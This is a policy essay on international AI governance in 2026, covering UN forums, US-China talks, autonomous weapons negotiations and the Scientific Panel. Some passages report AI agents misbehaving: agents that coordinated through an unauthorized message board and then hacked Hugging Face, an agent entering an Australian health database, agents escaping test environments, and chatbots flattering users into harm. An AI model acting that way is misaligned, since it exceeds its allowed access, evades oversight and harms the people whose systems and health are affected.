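Milei does not trust national regulators either. In his Assembly speech of 23 September 2026, he argued that giving the state power to regulate AI can also limit private initiative (Política Argentina, *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA*, 2026). He expected AI to multiply productivity by orders of magnitude that nobody yet understands, rejected warnings of general job losses, and said that prudence did not mean fear. He also called the UN a useless organization, though that complaint was about much more than AI (Idiart, *Javier Milei, ante la ONU*, 2026).

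Yet Milei said the West should lead in AI so that the technology reflects respect for life, liberty and private property, according to La Prensa's *Milei, sobre la IA* (2026). This is close to Trump's view of competition with China and hard to reconcile with Russia's complaints about Western dominance.

Argentina's offer to companies also shows why other governments want common rules. Milei promised limited liability to firms that operate with AI agents, while Argentines were debating a government bill that would allow companies with no employees. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) explains that such a company would be liable for damage only up to the assets its owners had put into it. If a thinly funded firm in Buenos Aires ran an agent that wrecked a hospital's records in Montevideo, the hospital might win in court and recover almost nothing.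 Critics of the bill, mostly civil society groups, warned of impunity. Supporters of light regulation can answer that rules written before anyone understands a technology often block useful products, and that courts can deal with actual damage later, though this second argument depends on someone being able to pay.

### Coalitions and a practical objection to the UN

The American alternative to UN governance combines national law, partnerships with chosen countries, and direct talks with rivals. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chain for chips and AI. He argued that governments should not look at AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he proposed "innovation sovereignty", in which free-market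 economies specialize and cooperate instead of each building every layer of the technology at home.

This connects partner countries to the companies that make the technology, which UN development bodies have struggled to do. But Washington largely sets the terms for joining, and the poorest countries have little to bring to a club of chipmakers, investors and mineral producers. Helberg was also answering European and other governments that want to own their infrastructure so that no foreign government can cut them off.

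*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, makes a more practical case against relying on the UN. It argues that bodies that need consensus among states are too slow for AI and likely to fail in an unforeseen crisis. The UN cannot enforce its resolutions, which would be worthless if the United States or China refused to comply, and it depends on member states for money, above all the United States. AEI also doubted that one set of initiatives could both make AI safe and distribute its benefits fairly.

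Critics are right that the UN is slow to make rules, but it is less slow to provide information. By the time the Assembly opened in September 2026, the Scientific Panel had published an account of how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board before they hacked the Hugging Face platform in July. The critics' points about enforcement and money are accurate, but they are partly self-fulfilling when an American official makes them, because American opposition is a large part of why the UN is weak. AEI's doubt about combining safety with redistribution is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on what Washington does.

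### The US-China incident channel

If the two leading AI powers agreed on safety measures, the UN's weakness would matter less. They have made a start. After Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States initially made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

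The leaders then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found the one-page Chinese statement light on detail. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

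On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail, describing a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents and a dialogue on how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). That agenda goes beyond a hotline. Assessing models before release is close to what Altman and Amodei asked the Council for, but it is in tension with Trump's demand in September to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted that demand with Xi's position.

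A week after Bessent's speech, however, the talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would happen after an alert, or what would count as a serious incident. Without a threshold, an American official who learned that an AI agent had escaped a test environment would have to guess whether to call Beijing, and might well decide to wait. It is unclear whether the November talks went ahead or produced anything.

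### The countries outside the deal

There is a good argument that even this limited arrangement matters more than anything the General Assembly can pass. Most frontier developers are in two countries, so two governments could restrain most of the dangerous work. Two governments can also agree more easily than 193, and these two have the intelligence services to monitor each other.

The Cold War offers some support for direct deals between powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space among themselves, and more than 100 other states then joined. But France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, which shows the limits of a deal between leading powers. President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly in September 2026 that France intends to take part in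 the race to develop frontier AI, and that every region should have its own large models. If he succeeds, an agreement between Washington and Beijing will cover a smaller part of the problem each year.

Countries without frontier developers mainly object that national rules and direct deals between powers leave them to bear the harm without a voice. Australia was the injured party when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. A US-China channel would carry a warning about a similar incident to Beijing, but Australia would have no guarantee of being told. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that the world needed a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power", according to the United Nations transcript. A year later, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that technology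 companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel.

Another risk is that the two governments will agree mainly on what suits them both. Before the 2026 Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported the call. A government embarrassed by an accident at one of its leading companies may prefer to settle the matter quietly with its rival.

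These objections are reasons to widen the bilateral channel, but they don't show that the UN could replace it. A UN vote can't stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, but the US and Chinese governments can, so progress on the most dangerous systems probably has to begin with them. A hotline between them can work without excluding other countries. The two governments could promise to warn any state whose systems an escaped agent has entered, and to send the Scientific Panel a summary once the danger has passed. Kratsios said he wanted to prevent the UN from gaining authority over American companies, and neither step would give it any.

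## Do states choose forums for advantage?

American officials object to international rules on their AI companies in any forum. Most other governments want rules or money from some forum, and they usually justify their choice by its mandate, saying that it has the experts or includes every country. These explanations are often true, but a government that chose a forum only because it had the votes there would give the same ones. Diplomats' actions are therefore better evidence of why they chose a forum than their explanations.

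Three kinds of behaviour suggest strategy:

- A government takes an issue to a new forum soon after failing to get its way in the old one.
- It favours the forum where it has more votes, or a veto.
- It defends a principle such as consensus in one meeting and abandons it in another.

Each of these behaviours can also have an innocent explanation. The old forum may have been unsuitable, or a new government may have changed policy, as the American one did after 2024. Other behaviour is evidence against a strategic motive, such as staying in a forum after repeated defeats or co-sponsoring a rival's draft.

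### One draft in three forums

Suppose 150 states support a draft on limiting AI in weapons. One permanent member of the Security Council and nine friendly governments oppose it, and the remaining 33 UN members abstain.

| Forum | Support | Opposition | Result | Effect if the draft had passed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 150 of 193 | 10 | Passes | Recommendation to all states |
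| Security Council | 14 of 15 | 1 permanent member | Fails | Could bind all states |
| CCW | Nearly all of 128 parties | 1 is enough | Fails | Protocol that binds states that accept it |

In the Assembly, the draft gets 94 per cent of the votes cast for or against. It would pass even if all 33 abstainers voted no, because it would still have 150 of 193 votes, or 78 per cent, and the stricter rule for peace and security requires two thirds. If every state voted, it would take 65 no votes to block the draft in the Assembly. In the Council one permanent member can block it, and in the CCW any party can.

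The 150 supporting states therefore have good reason to prefer the Assembly, and their main opponent has good reason to insist that the Council or the CCW has better experts. Both sides may sincerely believe their arguments. But the supporters win only in the Assembly, whose decision is not binding, so they still have to persuade their opponent if they want a treaty that restrains it.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

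The United States and China, the two rival AI powers, each brought a resolution to the General Assembly in 2024, and there is little sign that either did so to avoid a forum that suited it less. On 21 March the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on helping countries to build AI capacity. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the American draft, and more than 140, including the United States, co-sponsored the Chinese one. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

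Neither government had lost an argument in another forum, and each co-sponsored the other's draft. The Assembly was also the obvious choice because no other forum with a general mandate included every state, and the UN's only AI body at the time was a temporary group of experts who advised the Secretary-General.

There was more calculation in the wording. American diplomats tied safety to sustainable development, which made their text attractive to the developing countries that hold most of the Assembly's votes. Chinese diplomats included a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which many readers could take as criticism of American chip controls. Both texts left out military AI, and both went straight to the full Assembly. Bypassing the Second Committee suited the United States because the G77 proposes most of the drafts there and would have had more control over the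 wording.

The Biden administration took its more demanding technical work to smaller groups. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The network had ten members, not including China. This was partly a sensible division of labour, since few governments employed people who could test a frontier model. It also meant that Washington discussed general principles with 193 states but testing methods only with countries it trusted.

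### Autonomous weapons between Geneva and New York

The evidence that states choose forums strategically is much stronger for autonomous weapons. In 2013, members of the CCW agreed to discuss these weapons, and they held their first meeting on the subject the next year. At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed. Because the CCW decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block negotiations.

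Supporters of a treaty then turned to the First Committee in New York. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement there, and a year later Austria led the first resolution on the subject. The committee approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty.

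Each year the sponsors' resolution has gone a little further. The second set up talks in New York, the first on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The third urged the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The latest version had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

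These totals have barely moved in four years and the sponsors have kept their majority, but the opposition has changed. India moved from voting against to abstaining, while the United States, the strongest military power, voted for the first two resolutions and against the third.

A group that fails under consensus can be expected to move to a forum where it has a large majority. Its members also have a good reason to move other than seeking advantage, because more than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW and cannot take part in its decisions. Egypt, for example, signed the treaty in 1981 but never ratified it. Its delegate voted for the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in the First Committee and said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

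The sponsors also never abandoned the CCW in Geneva. In September 2025 Brazil told the CCW's expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations within the CCW. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The sponsors opened a second forum and used it to press the first, so "moving" the issue is too strong a word.

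### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

Pressure on the CCW peaked in autumn 2026. António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for a binding agreement. On 5 September the CCW's members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), which gave negotiators something to work from. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, open treaty negotiations.

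Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). With 128 parties to the treaty, supporters would probably have secured negotiations under a two-thirds rule. But the conference decides by consensus, and it agreed only that the expert group should work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments would decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

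The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia said that existing laws of war already covered the weapons. It also used procedural objections. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda and spent the whole week in informal meetings. By Rauf's account, its mandate for the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate omits the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on dropping a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

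Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the new mandate a significant step forward. It commits members to work on an instrument, whereas the previous mandate covered only "elements" of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was also pleased but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Russia gave up very little, since it can still object to the text in 2028.

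Treaty supporters could take negotiations outside the CCW, as states have done before. After CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and 107 of them adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2011 the United States and several other producers tried to pass an agreement with weaker rules through the CCW. About 50 states objected, and this time the consensus rule blocked the major powers.

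Rauf said the states that most wanted binding rules were increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere if the CCW remained blocked. They haven't yet done so, which suggests they care about more than winning a vote. A treaty written in a more favorable forum would have stronger terms, but Russia and the United States would have no duty to follow it.

### Consensus in Geneva, a majority in New York

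On 25 November 2026, four days after Russia had relied on consensus in Geneva, its draft on AI and development passed a vote in the Assembly's Second Committee despite 57 objections. In September, Russia's deputy ambassador had told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI should rest on consensus. After the November vote, Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus, EconoTimes reported.

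Russia's draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and addressed support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Russian diplomats denied that the draft duplicated other work. Yet duplication is one of Russia's main complaints about the First Committee's resolutions on autonomous weapons, a subject it thinks should stay in the CCW.

Western governments also changed their arguments. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the Russian draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. But Ireland co-sponsors the autonomous weapons resolutions, whose main purpose is to influence a separate process in Geneva. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, although New Zealand co-sponsors the same resolutions.

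The comparison is imperfect because the autonomous weapons sponsors had spent almost ten years in the CCW before they went to New York, while the Global Dialogue had met only once when Russia brought its draft. It is reasonable to give a new body more time than an old one that has stalled. But neither side seems to have a settled view on whether states may use one forum to hurry another, since each objects when the other has the majority.

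Some states followed a more consistent principle. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part in the Dialogue's second session, which matters more to countries that cannot afford to send a delegation than the choice of forum does.

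### Military AI and the REAIM summits

The CCW's mandate covers autonomous weapons but does not clearly extend to other ways armed forces use AI, such as analysing intelligence, planning operations and recommending targets to human officers. The Netherlands and South Korea took up these other uses in a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are outside the UN and issue non-binding statements.

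About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the statement of the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, where Russia has a vote but no veto. The General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

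The sponsors took work that had started among friendly governments to a body that includes every state, which is what critics of exclusive clubs usually ask for. They had lost nothing at the summits, so they were not moving to escape a defeat. The order still gave them an advantage, because about 60 states were already used to the draft's vocabulary by the time Russia saw it.

The vote was also easier to win because the text required little. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The next version added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, 63 states had co-sponsored it when the Dutch delegate presented it to the First Committee in October 2025, and the delegate said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to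 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The United States was by then among the opponents. If it had objected only to the UN, it could have continued with the summits, which have no secretariat and cannot bind anyone. But at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. This is good evidence that the United States changed its position mainly over military AI itself rather than the choice of forum.

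France's record suggests more concern with the choice of forum. In 2025 the First Committee approved a text on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The General Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with France, Russia and Israel among those against, according to the United Nations. Nine months later France chaired the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI and called for states to write rules together. France was willing to discuss dangerous AI in a body where it has a veto, but resisted an Assembly majority that wanted a say over nuclear command.

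French diplomats can reply that France, with Britain and the United States, had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it could accept the principle and still reject the resolution. The two texts also dealt with different systems, civilian laboratories' models and nuclear command networks. These have different owners, and no nuclear power likes other governments to discuss its command network. Even so, the nuclear powers have an obvious interest in discussing these networks among themselves, where the states that might suffer from a mistake cannot outvote them.

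### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

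China had not suffered a defeat at the UN that would give it reason to seek another forum. More than 140 states had co-sponsored its 2024 resolution, and that December it set up a group of friends at the UN with Zambia to promote AI capacity-building. Judged by votes alone, an organization with 29 members offers China less than the General Assembly does.

WAICO is headquartered in China, its founding members do not include the United States, and China is by far its strongest AI power. So China will probably have much more influence over WAICO's programme than over anything the Assembly's 193 members run jointly. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI.

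President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. The claim has substance because the UN's own AI fund had no money in September 2026, and a government prepared to pay for training and computing power may reasonably want to run the programme itself. Most donors channel much of their aid through their own agencies. The founding agreement also commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). As a guest he was unlikely to criticise his hosts, but he could have declined to attend.

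China's ambassador weakened its account two months later in the Security Council, when he criticized exclusive clubs that make countries take sides. He was obviously referring to the American-led Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, but WAICO is about the same size, with 29 founders. Whether it becomes another club depends on whom it admits and what it does. If it trains officials and lends computing power, it will in effect be an aid agency. If its members agree on technical standards in Shanghai and then vote for them as a bloc at the ITU, other governments will have good reason to see it as a way around the UN's wider membership.

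Some of the growth in AI forums also comes simply from governments wanting to host something successful and get credit for it. France invited company chiefs to the Security Council during its presidency, South Korea's president chaired the previous year's debate, and Shanghai already had a large annual AI conference that a new organization would make more important.

### Who gains from overlapping forums?

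International relations scholars disagree about whether having many forums favours strong states or weak ones. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented. In their view, these states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, which prevents weaker states from trading support on one issue for concessions on another. Powerful states also prefer one-off meetings that leave no strong institution behind, and they create or move to a new forum when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

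Daniel Drezner reached a similar conclusion in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) without assuming a deliberate plan. Every additional forum requires delegates, lawyers and time, which a large foreign ministry can spare and a small one cannot. As rules multiply, it also becomes harder to show clearly that a government has broken one, so small states lose some of the protection that clear rules give them.

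According to Tanner and colleagues, Geneva hosted three overlapping events in July 2026: the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, the ITU's AI summit from 7 to 10 July, and the annual forum on the UN's information society goals from 6 to 10 July. The Shanghai conference opened a week later. Holding three events in one city saves on flights, but a mission with two diplomats still has to choose which meetings to miss.

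Laurence Helfer's work on intellectual property, by contrast, showed that developing countries used other forums to question rules that rich countries had made at the WTO. Supporters of that view can point to autonomous weapons. If the CCW had been the only forum, Egypt and dozens of other states would have had no vote on the subject, and Russia could have delayed talks without explaining itself each year to a majority of more than 150 states.

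The two camps are partly measuring different things. Weaker and middle-sized states have used the Assembly to put autonomous weapons on the agenda, collect views and open talks to everyone, but they have not obtained a binding limit there on any military power that opposed it. It is also hard to show that the Assembly's votes caused the modest progress in Geneva. Support for negotiating on the CCW's draft may have grown because a Dutch chair spent three years improving it, or because governments had watched drones change the war in Ukraine.

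Whether overlapping forums hurt weak states depends on the alternative. They are worse for weak states than a single world forum that could bind everyone by majority vote, but no such forum exists or is likely to. Compared with a single forum that works by consensus, they give weak states another place to go. Benvenisti and Downs are most convincing about the agreements that powerful states choose to make, such as an AI testing network of ten governments or a bilateral channel for incidents. Helfer is most convincing about cases where a large group of states already agrees and one or two powers are blocking them.

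Some middle-sized states gain in a way that fits neither theory well. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the American summit in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. It has minerals that both powers want, and it can now ask each for better terms than it would get by dealing with only one. This gives it an advantage over its partners but little influence over the rules either group writes.

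The closest test of Helfer's view will come if the autonomous weapons talks fail in 2028 and treaty supporters follow the example of the Oslo process on cluster munitions. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban took a similar route in 2017, when 122 states adopted a treaty at a conference that the General Assembly had convened. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The cluster munitions ban has done somewhat better, because its members destroyed their stockpiles, but it did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. An autonomous weapons treaty made without the main producers could stigmatize the weapons and restrain the many armies that import them, but leave the companies and armed forces that develop the most advanced ones free to continue.

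## Does the development agenda leave room for catastrophic risk?

Many governments already wanted rules on autonomous weapons when Austria brought the subject to the General Assembly. Fewer treat catastrophic risk from civilian AI as their main concern. The UN's two new AI bodies, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, also work under a development mandate. Critics fear that governments will agree on training and computing power every year and never get to weapons misuse or loss of control.

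### Why access might crowd out risk

In a forum that works by consensus, the chairs look for points that no government opposes. Every government can support better training and more computing power if the text doesn't specify an amount or a donor. A useful text on loss of control has to specify which companies must test their models, who checks the results and what happens when a model fails. The United States rejects international rules on these questions, and Russia wants each state to settle them for itself. So even if no government argues against safety, the chairs leave these questions out or use vaguer wording, and the next meeting starts from the agreed text.

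Joris de Mooij makes a milder version of the argument in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). He thinks the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance.

Defenders of universal forums reply that AI rules will fail unless many states follow them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in Geneva in July 2026 that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight if national rules differ too much (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, said that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. A safeguard that works in English may therefore fail when someone asks for the same dangerous help in Quechua, and a small group of governments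 could easily miss that.

Broad participation matters more the faster dangerous capabilities spread. While only a few American and Chinese companies have them, the US and Chinese governments can impose most of the restraints needed. Once developers in thirty countries can adapt a model that helps with a biological weapon, a rule that only a few states follow will not achieve much. The critics mostly worry about the next few years and the defenders about the years after that, so both could be right.

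### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) presented its central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm.

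In six months of consultations, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The concern with safety was probably not confined to rich countries, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and civil society sent more than any other group. But "safety" can also mean protecting children from chatbots, so the ranking is weak evidence of how many people had catastrophic risk in mind.

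The co-chairs organized the meeting around four themes, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists in full:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- bridging AI divides, through capacity-building, access and digital foundations
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with the subtitle "interoperability and compatibility of approaches"
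- human rights, including transparency, accountability and human oversight

The subtitle of the safety theme narrowed it considerably, to interoperability. This means making different countries' rules and tests work together, which assumes that the countries have rules and tests. A facilitator opened the safety session by comparing AI rules to electric plugs: travellers' laptops work abroad because engineers invented adapters, and no country had to change its sockets. The comparison works well for two countries that both test medical software, but less well for frontier models, because many governments have no test for dangerous capabilities.

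The session still produced some serious safety proposals. Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired it, wanted governments to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. She also wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities, a traceable record of who had authorized each agent, and a reliable way to revoke its permissions. A hospital with such a system could tell whose agent was requesting patient records and block it. That would help against an agent that had escaped its developer's control, unless the agent had stolen someone else's identity.

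Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys gave an example of how much work even a shared vocabulary needs. His firm tried to build an AI model that matched one set of rules to another, and found that "transparency" had different meanings in different rules. In an international technical standard, it meant that developers could explain a model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping evidence such as system logs. Two governments could therefore use the same word in their incident reports and still be unable to compare the reports.

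Rebecca Finlay, the session's other co-chair and head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, called for precautionary action on the most severe risks, based on independent experts' advice. The day before, António Guterres had put safety first among his four priorities and asked for common baselines for frontier systems. The European Union said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need to share information quickly and prepare across borders, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The American delegate, Katie Strickland, emphasized adoption, economic growth and liberty.

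Speakers raised frontier risk, but few governments wanted the Dialogue to do anything specific about it. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found very little in the participants' statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The scholars thought universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. They saw less common ground on human rights, which the G77's statement did not mention.

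Some of the most direct discussion of extreme risks took place at a separate event. According to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, experts met under the auspices of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy to discuss a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. They had a study comparing eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the study's launch, reported that policy documents use different names for these risks but describe much the same dangers. If that is right, governments have more to agree on than their diplomats' statements suggested.

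### What the co-chairs found agreement on

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw convergence. Governments and other participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if they weighed its opportunities against its risks and built capacity as well as access. They wanted investment to close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills. They also wanted respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protection for children in particular. Finally, they agreed that no government, company or institution could govern AI alone.

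Frontier models, weapons and loss of human control do not appear in any of the four areas. This is the best evidence for the crowding-out claim, especially when compared with what the leaders of the safety session wrote less than two weeks later. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Bogantes Zamora called for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. One of the two is a minister from a developing country, so support for strict rules is not limited to rich countries.

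The summary is weaker evidence about the cause of the silence in Geneva. The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted a declaration on protecting minors online, and their other AI discussions centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Their final texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI. No G77 country belongs to the G7, though a few attended as guests, and the leaders still found it easiest to agree about protecting children. The Security Council, which has no development mandate, has not adopted limits on frontier AI either. Disagreement among the powers probably explains more of the silence in Geneva than developing countries' interest in access does.

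Timing may also have mattered. The co-chairs held most of their consultations before the summer's AI agent incidents became widely known and before company chiefs called in September for slower development. A summary of an early July meeting could not reflect much of that.

### The Scientific Panel's findings

The Scientific Panel works under the same limits as the Dialogue, but it has not avoided the subject of catastrophic risk. One of the main arguments in its preliminary report is that policymakers who wait for firm scientific evidence about AI's dangers may get it only after the chance to prevent them has passed.

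Two of its figures, as Tanner and colleagues summarized them, are relevant to both sides of the argument. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. A development minister could cite the first figure to ask for a share of the computing power, and a security official could cite it to argue that two governments control most of the places where a disaster might start.

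The Panel also found that access alone will not close the AI divide, because countries need the infrastructure, talent and institutions to influence how others develop the technology. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. Its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

In September, as the General Assembly opened, the Panel went further with a brief on AI agents and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The brief covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Tanner and colleagues had said the next briefs would cover the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work, so the Panel seems to have responded to the attack within about two months.

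The Panel's members can publish a finding that Washington dislikes, but diplomats need Washington's agreement to turn it into a common position. The development agenda is therefore much more likely to crowd out catastrophic risk in the Dialogue than in the Panel. The Panel must present its work at each Dialogue, but governments don't have to respond. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complained that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks and asked for a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the negotiations before May 2027.

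### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments that wanted stronger action organized outside the UN's own forums. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal whose text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three demands:

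- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

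A capability threshold is a test result that triggers a response. For example, governments might agree to meet whenever a model can guide a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. They have not yet agreed on any such thresholds. The first demand is also incomplete, because the signatories demanded "mandatory" testing from companies but did not specify who would compel them.

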